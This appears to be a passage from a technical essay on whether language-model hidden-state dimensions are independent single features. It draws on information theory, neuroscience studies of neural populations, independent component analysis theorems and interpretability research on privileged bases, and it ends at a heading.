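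The distribution of correlations distinguishes these two cases, since the correlations scatter around zero in one and are all equal in the other. *Second type of criticality in the brain uncovers rich multiple-neuron dynamics* uses such a distribution to study recordings from the motor cortex of macaques. Correlations between neurons were weak on average but varied widely, and the paper's network model links that spread to low-dimensional activity. A more direct test for a language model would be to predict one hidden-state dimension from many others on texts not used to fit the predictor.

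### Adding up the pairs

Total correlation is not the sum of the pairwise values. Qwen 3.5-4B has about 3.28 million pairs of dimensions, and at the running-text average of 0.0009 bits per pair, the pairwise values sum to about 2,950 bits. This exceeds 2,559 bits, the maximum total correlation of 2,560 signs.

The sum of pairwise mutual information can exceed the total correlation because it counts the same dependence repeatedly. Three identical copies of a fair sign have a total correlation of 2 bits, but each of the three pairs shares 1 bit, so the sum is 3 bits. The sum can also be too low. If the third sign is the product of two independent fair signs, the three are dependent but every pair shares 0 bits.

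In a small group of weakly dependent dimensions, the sum of pairwise mutual information is often a good approximation of the total correlation. Ten of the dimensions built from 290 numbers form 45 pairs, whose signs share about 0.045 bits in total, while the ten signs have separate entropies adding up to 10 bits. Anyone who examined only that group would conclude that the dimensions were practically independent. But the sum grows with the square of the number of dimensions, while the largest possible total correlation grows only linearly. At 0.0009 bits per pair, the sum exceeds that maximum at about 2,200 dimensions.

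### The retina

Neuroscientists encountered this problem in biological neurons. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues described recordings from 40 ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, in a salamander retina exposed to films of natural scenes. They noted whether each cell fired in each 20-millisecond window. Correlations between cells ranged from −0.03 to 0.5, but 90% lay between −0.02 and 0.1.

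Treating the cells as independent was accurate to within a few percent for most pairs but badly wrong for the population. Seven cells fired in the same window about 1,000 times as often as independence predicted, and ten cells about 100,000 times as often. Ten-cell events happened several times a minute, whereas independent cells would have produced one every three weeks.

Such events could come from special interactions among large groups of cells, or from many weak pairwise effects acting together. To find out which, Schneidman and colleagues built a pairwise maximum entropy model. Of all the probability distributions that match the firing rate of every cell and the correlation of every pair, this model has the highest entropy, so it adds as little further structure as possible. In groups of ten cells, it accounted for about 90% of the total correlation (which neuroscientists usually call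 multi-information), so most of the joint structure in those groups came from pairwise effects.

In the retina, researchers could recover most of the structure of a small group of neurons from its pairs, as long as they didn't round the weak correlations to zero. This differs from the joint dependence between two signs and their product, where the pairs contribute nothing.

Schneidman and colleagues then looked at how total correlation grew with group size. Up to 15 cells, it rose almost exactly with the square of the number of cells, as a sum over pairs would. If that trend continued to about 200 cells, total correlation would equal the sum of the cells' separate entropies, and the population would be frozen in a single pattern. The researchers noted that this does not literally happen, since the cells keep firing in variable patterns, but concluded that groups of that size must be very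 strongly ordered.

### The objection to extrapolation

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2009), in *Pairwise Maximum Entropy Models for Studying Large Biological Systems*, replied that a pairwise model's good fit to a small group of neurons provides almost no information about how well it would fit a larger group. They measured the model's failure by the share of the total correlation it leaves unexplained. In a small enough group, this share is always small and grows in proportion to the number of neurons minus two, whatever the true distribution is.

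The test for "small enough" is the average number of neurons that fire in one window. If each neuron fires in 1% of windows, the crossover comes at about 100 neurons, where that average is one, and researchers can extrapolate only from data well above that size. Roudi and colleagues put the average at about 0.35 for one of the data sets of Schneidman and colleagues, which is too low to justify extrapolation.

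They also argued that the size at which the curves meet is essentially meaningless. Adding a neuron to a group can't reduce the group's joint entropy. But if total correlation kept growing with the square of the group's size and reached the sum of the neurons' separate entropies at 200 neurons, the joint entropy would begin to fall at 100, so the quadratic growth must stop well before 200.

This objection applies to the claims that pairwise correlations explain nearly all the dependence and that larger populations follow the same curve. It does not affect the excess of simultaneous firing, which Schneidman and colleagues measured directly in 40 cells.

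*A Simple Mechanism for Beyond-Pairwise Correlations in Integrate-and-Fire Neurons* (Leen and Shea-Brown, 2015) describes simulations of neurons that received a mixture of shared and private random input and fired when their voltage crossed a threshold. Each neuron fired in 10% of time windows, and pairs had a correlation of 0.1. A model based only on firing rates and pairwise correlations described groups of eight well, but above about 30 neurons it clearly failed to predict how many would fire together.

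The same thing happens in an even simpler model, in which each neuron fires whenever a correlated Gaussian input is above zero. A Gaussian distribution has no structure beyond its means and pairwise correlations, so the extra structure in the output comes from the threshold. Taking the signs of Gaussian dimensions also applies a threshold, so the signs may have dependence that a pairwise model of them does not reproduce, even when correlations fully describe the original values.

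In *The structured 'low temperature' phase of the retinal population code*, Ioffe and Berry (2017) later studied up to 128 salamander ganglion cells with a model that also matched how many cells fired at once. They concluded that the population was in a strongly structured state, in which activity patterns formed clusters. This state persisted when they reduced the light a thousandfold, and the many weak correlations contributed substantially to it. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such models. Some read a peak in one of the models' statistics as evidence that the retina sits at a critical point, while others attribute the peak to unmeasured shared influences or to the presence of any correlation at all.

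### A valid lower bound from pairs

Total correlation cannot be measured directly in large populations because there are too many possible patterns. One hundred neurons, each either firing or silent, have about 10³⁰ possible patterns (*Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, 2024). The signs of 2,560 hidden-state dimensions have about 10⁷⁷⁰ possible patterns.

Pairwise mutual information can still give a lower bound on the total correlation if the chosen pairs form no loops. We can build a tree by attaching each new dimension to exactly one dimension already in it. All the earlier dimensions together give at least as much information about the new one as that single dimension does, so the sum of mutual information along the connections can't exceed the total correlation. For three identical copies of a sign, a tree uses two of the three pairs and gives the exact total correlation,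 2 bits.

Chow and Liu introduced the best such tree in 1968. Lynn, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Exactly solvable statistical physics models for large neuronal populations*, found it by starting from any neuron and repeatedly adding the strongest connection between the tree and a neuron outside it. They applied the method to 1,485 neurons in the hippocampus of a mouse running through a virtual environment, using about 70,000 video frames.

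The average pair of neurons shared only 0.00029 bits of mutual information, less than nearly all the averages for language models, and 9% of pairs shared a significant amount. But the best tree contained 26.2 bits, more than 50 times as much as a random tree. That was 14.4% of the sum of the neurons' individual entropies, equivalent to fixing the states of 214 randomly chosen neurons. The tree also correctly predicted that about 50 or more neurons would fire together roughly 100 times as often as they would if they were independent.

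The sum over pairs also fails to measure total dependence here. About 1.1 million pairs at 0.00029 bits each add up to roughly 320 bits, but the separate entropies total only about 182 bits.

Lynn and colleagues attribute the tree's success to a few pairs with far more mutual information than average. When dependence is spread evenly, the bound is much weaker, so a low tree bound is not evidence of joint independence. For 2,560 dimensions built from 290 numbers, the best tree of sign pairs gives a bound of only about 33 bits, although the true total correlation is at least 1,262 bits.

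For a language model of that width, an average of 0.0009 bits per pair guarantees very little. A random tree has 2,559 connections, which together would contain about 2.3 bits on average, so the best tree must contain at least that much. How much more it contains depends on the strongest pairs, and a random sample of 1,000 pairs misses most of them.

Calculating all the sign pairs takes little compute, so researchers could find the best tree for any of the four language models. However, choosing the largest estimates also selects the largest errors. With 2,560 independent signs, the best tree would appear to contain about 0.9 bits in a sample of 25,600 independent tokens, but about 12 bits in a sample with only 2,000 effective observations. Researchers can avoid this selection effect by choosing the tree on half of the texts and measuring it on the other half.

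Tree models can't detect dependence that appears only among three or more variables. *Statistical physics of large-scale neural activity with loops* (2024) extends the method to certain networks with loops, which adds a term for the information two neurons together provide about a third, beyond their pairwise dependencies.

### Redundancy and synergy

That additional information is called synergy. Redundancy, its opposite, is information that each of several variables supplies alone. In the three-sign example, s₁ and s₂ separately give no information about s₃ but together give 1 bit, all of it synergistic. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ were copies of one another, the 1 bit would be redundant.

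Partial information decomposition tries to separate the two in general. It divides the information that two sources X₁ and X₂ give about a target Y into four parts, which must satisfy three equations:

I(Y; X₁) = redundant + unique to X₁

I(Y; X₂) = redundant + unique to X₂

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so the method needs a separate definition, usually of redundancy. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) points out that researchers have proposed many such definitions, with different requirements and interpretations.

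The choice of redundancy definition can completely change the decomposition. Suppose the target consists of two independent fair signs, and X₁ gives the first and X₂ the second. One common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts of information that each source provides separately about the target. Each source provides 1 bit, so this definition gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, even though the sources are independent. Another definition, BROJA, gives no redundancy or synergy and assigns 1 bit of unique information to each source.

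The full decomposition also becomes unmanageable quickly. Two sources require four parts, three require 18, four require 166 and five require 7,579.

O-information avoids the list of parts and gives a single number for any group of n variables:

Ω = (n − 2)H(X) + Σ [H(Xᵢ) − H(X without Xᵢ)].

Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. For the two signs and their product, Ω is 2 + 3(1 − 2) = −1 bit. For three copies of one sign, it is 1 + 3(1 − 1) = +1 bit. If a layer contained both groups, independent of each other, Ω would be zero even though the total correlation was 3 bits.

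O-information therefore can't replace total correlation as a test of joint independence. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that O-information doesn't show whether a particular variable takes part in redundancy or synergy. Computing it also requires the entropy of the whole group. Twenty signs have about a million combinations, so 25,600 tokens are too few to estimate that entropy without assumptions about the distribution, such as that the underlying values are Gaussian.

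*Localizing synergies of hidden factors across complex systems* (2025) uses the Gaussian case to study variables that mix several independent hidden factors. Together, one such variable and its factors never have positive O-information. The same would hold for a hidden-state dimension that mixed several independent Gaussian features. The features would give no information about one another until we knew the dimension's value.

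### Joint information in trained networks

Studies of artificial networks have found both kinds of shared information, but the studies define units differently and measure information about different things. *Shannon observables* (2025) reports that redundancy generally rises while a handwritten-digit classifier is trained, as the label becomes available from more individual neurons, and that the network comes to depend less on any particular neuron.

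In convolutional image networks, Safaai and colleagues found that groups of three channels contained information about the classification margin that none of their pairs contained. The ratio of this extra information to what pairs added over single channels rose from about 0.2–0.3 near the input to 0.4–0.55 near the output, so pairwise measurements missed more in later layers. They also tested definitions of redundancy. Under the one that takes the smaller contribution, a channel's redundancy was almost identical to its own information about the task (correlation 0.99) and did not reflect how much the channels overlapped.

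The main result for language models comes from Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between tokens. As a model wrote 100-token responses, they recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token. They then applied a time-series version of the decomposition to every pair of heads and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.

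Heads in the middle layers ranked as relatively synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as relatively redundant. The same pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and among the expert modules of a DeepSeek model. In Pythia-1B, it was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on math problems more than adding noise to random or redundant heads.

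A ranking shows which heads are more synergistic than others but not how much synergy the model contains. The measurements also use only the length of each head's output, not its direction, and each calculation covers just two heads. They are evidence that training organises how components share information, but they do not measure the total correlation of hidden-state dimensions.

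## When independent dimensions would be single features

A proof from independent component analysis (ICA) shows that independent dimensions each represent a single feature under four strict conditions: the features are independent, there are no more features than dimensions, at most one feature is Gaussian, and the dimensions are exactly independent. Low pairwise mutual information in a language model provides little evidence about the first three conditions and does not establish the fourth.

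### Comon's theorem

In *Independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) illustrate the method (ICA) with two people speaking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with unknown weights. ICA tries to recover the voices by finding combinations of the recordings that are as independent as possible. A hidden state has the same form, h = Wf, with features in place of voices and dimensions in place of recordings.

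*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) gives the standard definition of independent component analysis and a theorem on when independent outputs are single features. Suppose a rotation mixes independent features, of which at most one is Gaussian. If the outputs are pairwise independent, each output is one of the features, apart from order and scale. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) restates the theorem to say that, under these conditions, pairwise independence, joint independence and one feature per output are equivalent. Two independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and their product are pairwise but not jointly independent. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because no rotation of independent quantities produces these three variables.

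The restriction to rotations loses little generality. In a layer with as many features as dimensions, all scaled to a variance of 1, if the dimensions are uncorrelated, the rows of W are perpendicular and have unit length. W is therefore a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

The rest of the proof depends on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, state as follows: if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, any variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian. Comon's result then takes four steps:

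1. Two independent dimensions can share only Gaussian features.
2. At most one feature is Gaussian, so they share at most one.
3. Their rows in W are perpendicular. If they shared exactly one feature, the dot product of the rows would be the product of two nonzero weights, which can't be zero. So they share none.
4. Each feature therefore appears in only one dimension. There are as many features as dimensions and no dimension is empty, so each dimension contains exactly one feature.

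For example, if two independent features are each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, their joint values fill a square. A 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond, and the two new dimensions are uncorrelated but dependent, because when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero. Their mutual information is 0.44 bits. Only rotations that line the square's sides up with the axes again bring this to zero.

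Sign mutual information would not detect the difference. Two perpendicular lines through the centre of a square always cut it into four equal parts, so the signs are independent at every angle. The same is true of any two independent features that have the same continuous distribution, symmetric around zero. Nalagatla and colleagues measured only signs, so even a result of exactly zero would not show that the theorem's condition holds.

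### More features than dimensions

The Darmois–Skitovich theorem applies to any number of features. If the dimensions are exactly independent and the features are independent and non-Gaussian, each feature must lie along a single axis, which rules out the pentagon.

Independence between dimensions would not rule out two features at opposite ends of each axis. In that case, we couldn't tell from the distribution of hidden states how many features a dimension contains. Wang and Seigal cite the result that, for non-Gaussian sources, the data determine the feature directions if and only if no two of them lie on the same line. Opposite features lie on the same line, so f₁ − f₂ could equally well be one feature that takes positive and negative values.

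When directions are in general position, ICA can in principle find many more of them than there are dimensions. Wang and Seigal prove that this remains possible with one Gaussian source as long as there are at most m(m − 1)/2 sources in m dimensions, which is about 3.3 million for 2,560 dimensions. But they also point out that when sources outnumber dimensions, knowing the directions isn't enough to recover the sources without a further assumption, such as sparsity.

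### Nearly independent is not enough

The four-step proof has no approximate version that would cover the published measurements. Its first step uses exact independence to draw a conclusion about which features two dimensions share. Two dimensions with a small amount of mutual information can still share all their features, because a sum of many independent quantities is close to Gaussian, and Gaussian quantities can share features and still be independent.

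Suppose a layer has 2,560 independent features, each active at a fixed strength on 1% of inputs, and a random rotation spreads them over 2,560 dimensions. There is no superposition, and no feature is Gaussian. Every dimension is still a mixture of all 2,560 features, and so is far from being a single feature.

The dimensions are exactly uncorrelated. About 26 features are active at a time, but the number varies by input, and when more are active, all the dimensions tend to be larger in magnitude. This accounts for most of the remaining dependence, which is only about 0.0003 bits per pair. That matches the lowest of the eight averages that Nalagatla and colleagues reported. The signs alone share even less information.

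If the features themselves are Gaussian, even exact independence tells us nothing about the axes. Two independent Gaussian features with a mean of zero and a variance of 1 have the joint density

p(x₁, x₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2).

This density depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of points looks the same after any rotation. It is also the product of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂, so the coordinates are independent in every rotated basis. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states that the whole group of rotations is compatible with the data, and that two Gaussian sources are enough to cause this. The Gaussian is the only distribution that has both this rotational symmetry and independent coordinates.

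Hyvärinen and Oja explain that a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA looks for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian. When dimensions are nearly independent, the shape of each one's distribution is therefore useful evidence of whether it is a single feature. Spiky, far from Gaussian values would make a single feature more plausible, while bell-shaped values would fit a dense mixture just as well as a single feature.

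### Networks trained towards independence

Some training methods for image networks push the dimensions of the output towards independence on purpose. The aim is to prevent collapse, in which the network gives every image the same output. *VICReg* (2021) describes a method that shows a network two altered versions of each image and trains it to give them similar outputs. A second term in the loss keeps the variance of every dimension from shrinking, and a third penalises covariance between dimensions. In the notation of *Radial-VCReg* (2026), where C is the covariance matrix of d output dimensions, the third term is

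c = (1/d) Σ C²ᵢⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j.

A covariance penalty removes only linear relationships between dimensions. Some self-supervised methods apply it to the output of a projector, a small extra network that researchers discard after training. *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations* (Mialon, Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) argues that this pushes the projector's input dimensions towards pairwise independence if the projector has random weights and nonlinear units. Two quantities are independent if and only if every function of one is uncorrelated with every function of the other, and such a projector computes many of these functions. With a linear projector, the penalty only decorrelates the input dimensions.

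Their proof for projectors with several layers has a weak step, where it cites Comon's theorem to claim that pairwise independence carries back through a random linear layer. But if the values on one side of the layer are jointly independent and non-Gaussian, the theorem implies the opposite, because a rotation preserves their independence only if it just reorders them or flips their signs, and a random rotation also mixes them. The theorem also doesn't cover learned projectors, which people use in practice. In the experiments of Mialon and colleagues, random projectors generally left less pairwise dependence than learned ones.

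*LeJEPA* (2025) sets a stricter target, an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction. The paper proves that this equal spread minimises the expected prediction error when the network's later tasks are unknown. If a network reached the target, its dimensions would be exactly independent, and they would remain so under any rotation of the axes. Their independence would therefore give no reason to interpret one set of axes rather than another.

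Das and Chaudhari (2026) report in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that trained networks don't reach this target. LeJEPA's penalty projects a batch of outputs onto random directions and checks whether each projection looks Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari built batches of 256 outputs that were meant to fill 64 dimensions but were confined to 48, and adjusted them to minimise the penalty. Every such batch passed the test as Gaussian, as did 90% of batches confined to 32 dimensions. Larger batches made the missing dimensions easier to detect, but more random directions didn't. Each random direction combines a little of every dimension, so a batch with missing dimensions looks almost Gaussian along nearly any single direction.

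They also found that an output vector's length and direction are statistically dependent, which can't be true of an isotropic Gaussian. The loss term that pulls two versions of an image together is larger for long vectors, and versions of ambiguous images differ most, so training gives ambiguous images shorter vectors.

Das and Chaudhari then replaced LeJEPA's penalty with separate penalties on lengths and directions. On a 100-class image dataset, the new version reached 81.0% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for the original. Adding a penalty on the dependence between length and direction reduced that dependence about sixfold, but accuracy fell to 80.0%. The differences are small and come from three training runs per method, but they suggest that some dependence is useful to the network.

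### Features that depend on one another

Comon's theorem also assumes that the features are independent, which is hard to believe of language. Suppose one dimension is active whenever the text mentions an animal (10% of inputs) and another whenever it mentions a dog (2%). Every dog is an animal. Learning that an animal is present raises the probability of a dog from 2% to 20%, and learning that none is present reduces it to zero. The mutual information is

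H₂(0.02) − 0.1 × H₂(0.2) = 0.141 − 0.072 = 0.069 bits.

So two perfectly interpretable dimensions would share almost as much information as the most dependent pair in any of the four language models (0.073 bits).

Mixing the features can hide this dependence. Suppose a layer has 2,560 features with equal variance, each in its own dimension, and they form 1,280 pairs like animal and dog, with no dependence between pairs. A random rotation makes every dimension a mixture of all the features. Among the 3.3 million pairs of rotated dimensions, the most dependent pair has about 0.0005 bits of mutual information between its signs. The average over all pairs is very low both before and after the rotation. Researchers who rejected the layer with strongly dependent pairs would reject the original, where they could read each feature from a single dimension.

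Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, looked for this kind of dependence in word embeddings, which represent each word by a single vector. They applied ICA to 300-dimensional embeddings, and many of the resulting components have an obvious meaning. For example, the words with the largest values on one component are "dishes", "sauce" and "fried", and on another they are "beer", "ale" and "brewing".

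ICA had made the components uncorrelated but not independent. To measure the remaining dependence, Oyama and colleagues scaled every component S to a variance of 1 and averaged Sᵢ²Sⱼ² over all words. Independent components give an average of 1. An average above 1 means that words with a large value on one component, positive or negative, tend to have a large value on the other. The food and beer components gave 1.93, and components for DNA and for acids gave 2.32, largely because of words such as "ribose" that belong to both. The food component and one for statesmen and philosophers gave 0.99.

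They then asked GPT-4o mini which of two components was closer in meaning to a third. It chose the one with the highest value of this measure 69% of the time and the other, drawn at random from the lowest 30%, 27% of the time. The remaining cases were undecided. So the dependence that remains after ICA reflects relationships between meanings. The study covers only one type of static word embedding, and hidden states in a transformer may behave differently.

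Features don't always have to be independent for ICA to work. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) shows that a weaker condition can be enough to recover the mixing: the average of each feature must stay the same whatever the value of any other. Features that merely become large together, with signs that vary independently, meet this condition. The animal and dog features do not, because the average of the dog feature is higher when an animal is present. Under the weaker condition, non-Gaussian values alone no longer guarantee a unique answer.

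Some features can't be split into independent dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to find groups of related directions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In one group, the days of the week lie in order on a circle. To test whether such a two-dimensional feature is two separate features, they rotated it through many angles, estimated the mutual information between the two coordinates at each angle, and took the minimum, which they call the separability index. A value near zero means that some rotation splits the feature into independent parts.

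No rotation makes the two coordinates of a circle independent. If the seven days were equally common and formed exact, evenly spaced points, the mutual information between the coordinates would be at least 1.95 bits at every rotation. The day of the week is a single, interpretable property, but it occupies two dependent dimensions in any basis that contains its plane. Engels and colleagues also used interventions to show that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

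A low index is harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues note that a Gaussian cloud always counts as separable, since a suitable rotation makes its coordinates independent. If the cloud is round, every rotation does this, and the test can't show which of the resulting coordinate pairs is meaningful.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, allow for features that need several dimensions. They learn a rotation that makes groups of dimensions as independent as possible, and merge two groups when the mutual information between them stays too high. They tested this on a toy autoencoder with 12 dimensions and two sets of 20 features, with at most one feature from each set active at a time. The method separated the two sets almost perfectly, into six dimensions each. Each group still held its 20 features in superposition,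 so independence between the groups identified the sets but not the individual features.

### Nonlinear mixtures

Everything so far assumes that features combine linearly. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that if the mixing can be nonlinear, independence identifies nothing without further assumptions. In a disentangled representation, each dimension follows one underlying factor of the data, such as the position or colour of an object. They showed that for any set of two or more independent factors with a joint density, there are other sets of variables with exactly the same distribution in which each variable depends on all the original factors.

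For two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, the alternative takes three steps to build:

1. Treat each value as a percentile and replace it with the matching value of a standard Gaussian. The pair (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0).
2. Rotate the Gaussian pair by 45 degrees, which gives (0.91, 0.91). The result is still a pair of independent Gaussians.
3. Turn each value back into a percentile, which gives (0.82, 0.82).

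The outputs are again independent and uniform. But if the second factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the first stays the same, the outputs change from (0.82, 0.82) to (0.50, 0.97). Because changing one factor changes both outputs, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) argues that a representation that is disentangled for one set of factors must be entangled for the other. The data can't show which set is the real one, because both sets generate the same data.

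The linear theorem relied on the difference between a square and a diamond, but here the final step reshapes the diamond-like mixture into a square again. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the result is intuitive for Gaussian factors but holds equally for uniform ones, even though rotation changes their distribution.

An older method, the Darmois construction, can produce independent outputs even from dependent factors. For two mixed quantities x₁ and x₂, the first output is the percentile of x₁ among all inputs, and the second is the percentile of x₂ among inputs with the same x₁. The second output is uniform whatever x₁ is, so the two outputs are independent. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that this works whether or not the original sources were independent, so independent outputs don't show that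 there were independent sources.

These results bear on hidden states because a network computes its features by nonlinear steps. Exactly independent dimensions in a layer could be the factors people care about or a scrambled alternative with the same statistics. As *A Sober Look* says, the theorem does not make the task hopeless in practice, since real networks and data have structure that may favour one solution. However, Locatello and colleagues found that although training methods enforced the statistical properties they aimed for, apparently nobody could identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

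### What makes neurons specialise

If independence doesn't give each feature its own dimension, penalising activity in neurons that can't go negative might. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) analysed a linear autoencoder with more neurons than sources (their word for the underlying variables). Its neurons' activity must stay at or above zero, a linear readout must recover every source exactly, and training minimises the average squared activity plus a penalty on the weights.

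If two uncorrelated sources, s₁ and s₂, each have a mean of zero and values between −1 and 1, a neuron that encodes only one of them needs an offset of 1 to avoid going negative. With one neuron for each source, the offsets add 1² + 1² = 2 to the total average squared activity. A mixed neuron, s₁ + s₂ + b, has the same variance as the two separate neurons combined, so any difference in average squared activity comes only from the offsets.

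The offset b has to cancel the lowest value that the *sum* ever takes. If both sources are sometimes −1 on the same input, b must be 2, which costs 4, and separate neurons are cheaper. If the sources are never low together and their sum never falls below −1.2, b can be 1.2, which costs 1.44, and the mixed neuron is cheaper. The balance tips when the lowest sum is −√2, or about −1.41. (A single mixed neuron can't encode both sources, so the full theorem compares complete codes.)

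How often the low combination occurs doesn't matter in this comparison as long as the sources stay uncorrelated. In one experiment by Dorrell and colleagues, removing a single corner data point switched the best code from separate to mixed neurons. They prove that neurons specialise whenever the data include every combination of the sources' extreme values, even if the sources are otherwise strongly dependent. A measure of total dependence between the sources did not predict which datasets would produce specialised neurons.

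Nonlinear networks showed the same tendency. Dorrell and colleagues trained one to report which region of an image contained a bright pixel and where in that region the pixel was. Neurons mixed the two variables much more when the data was missing combinations at its corners than when it had the same amount of dependence but kept the corners. Without the non-negativity constraint and the activity penalty, neurons did not specialise even when the variables were independent.

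For animal and dog, the theory gives a surprising answer. The combination "dog but not animal" never occurs, so one corner is missing. With two sources centred on their means, neurons specialise only if every choice of weights w₁ and w₂ that combines both sources satisfies

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂ cov(s₁, s₂) > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)².

For w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the left side is 0.0064 − 0.036 = −0.030 and the right side is 0.010, so the condition fails. The lowest-energy code has a neuron for dogs and another for "animal other than a dog", rather than one for all animals, because the second neuron saves energy by staying silent when the dog neuron is active. These two neurons share only 0.002 bits, compared with 0.069 for animal and dog. The theorem defines the second neuron as mixed because it depends on both sources, though a person could easily understand it.

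Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove a related result for networks that classify their inputs. They assume that hidden variables, called latents, generate each input, and ask when a network that classifies as well as possible recovers them. Its neurons match the latents one to one, up to order and scale, under these assumptions:

- The network has exactly as many neurons as there are latents.
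- The neurons can't be negative, and among equally accurate solutions training selects the one with the least activity.
- Each class is equally common and sets the typical size of every latent. Within a class, the latents are independent, non-negative and exponentially distributed.
- The latents have the same total entropy in every class.

The latents are independent only within a class. Across classes, they can depend on one another, and so can the neurons that match them. Suppose there are two latents and three classes, and the latents' average sizes are 4 and 0.25 in the first class, 1 and 1 in the second, and 0.25 and 4 in the third. This satisfies the theorem's conditions, but over all inputs the two latents have a correlation of −0.25. The network's neurons would each represent exactly one latent and still be clearly dependent.

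In simulations with ten random starts per setting, networks with ReLU outputs converged slowly to one latent per neuron, while networks whose outputs could be negative kept mixing latents. Moderate departures from independence within a class did little harm, but latents that could take negative values did much more. The coordinates of a transformer's residual stream can be positive or negative, so the theorem fits a layer of ReLU neurons better than the dimensions that Nalagatla and colleagues measured.

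Requiring exactly as many neurons as latents also rules out superposition. Zhou and Klindt's separate theorem for layers with fewer neurons than latents requires that only a few latents are active at a time, that the correct label depends on them through a small enough number of linear combinations, and that those combinations differ for any two different sparse sets of latents. The part of the hidden state that the classifier uses then contains enough information to recover every latent, but recovering them takes a sparse decoder that uses all the dimensions together. When the decoder had to learn the latent directions without labels, its estimates correlated at about 0.86 with the true latents if only one was active at a time, and notably less as more were active.

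## Whether features line up with single dimensions in practice

A feature is unlikely to coincide with a single dimension by chance, because a space with thousands of dimensions has far more directions than axes. For features to line up with dimensions, something in the architecture or training has to treat the axes differently from other directions, which makes the basis *privileged*. Trained transformers have privileged axes, but the clearest evidence concerns a few dimensions with extreme values. The main evidence that ordinary dimensions are readable comes from Nalagatla and colleagues, who did not compare a model's own axes with random ones.

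### Neurons

When a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, its effect depends on the choice of axes. For example, a ReLU turns the state (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the state by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). Training can therefore favor arranging features around neurons, though giving each feature its own neuron requires much stricter conditions.

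Two early studies of image networks disagreed about whether single units are easier to interpret than other directions. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random directions in the same layer. Both sets looked coherent, so the paper found no reason to prefer the units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) measured how well each unit's active regions matched labelled objects, textures and colours. Randomly rotating the layer preserved its information, but far fewer coordinates then matched a label.

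The two studies used different standards. One relied on people finding a theme in small sets of images, which they can do for almost any set of similar images. Bau and colleagues counted matches with existing labels and used the rotated layer as a baseline. Their evidence for the neuron basis is therefore stronger, but it covers only concepts that someone had labelled.

Many researchers studying language models have turned from neurons to learned dictionaries. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. In late 2025, however, Transluce reported that circuits built from a language model's own neurons can be about as sparse as circuits built from autoencoder features. Such circuits help trace a computation, but they don't show that each neuron has one meaning, because a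 neuron can belong to different small circuits on different inputs.

### Outliers in the residual stream

No nonlinearity acts on the coordinates of the residual stream one at a time. Each layer reads the stream through one set of matrices and writes to it through another. If we rotate the stream and apply the inverse rotation in the matrices that read from it, the model computes the same function, apart from a small effect of normalisation. Any single dimension should therefore be no different from a random direction.

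Yet large language models have a few dimensions whose values can be 20 times larger than those of any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream dimensions. They found 20 to 60 dimensions with extreme values in a typical layer.

They tested for a privileged basis with kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one hidden state with D values, mean μ and standard deviation σ,

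kurtosis = (1/D) Σ (h_d − μ)⁴ / σ⁴.

If every feature points in a random direction, its contributions to the coordinates of a hidden state look like draws from a Gaussian. Sums of Gaussians are also Gaussian, so the kurtosis of the coordinates, averaged over many tokens, should be 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian. In the trained model the average was far higher, but after a random rotation of the same hidden states it was almost exactly 3. An average above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but an average of 3 is not evidence against one, because features with Gaussian values would also produce it.

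Elhage and colleagues then tested the possible causes:

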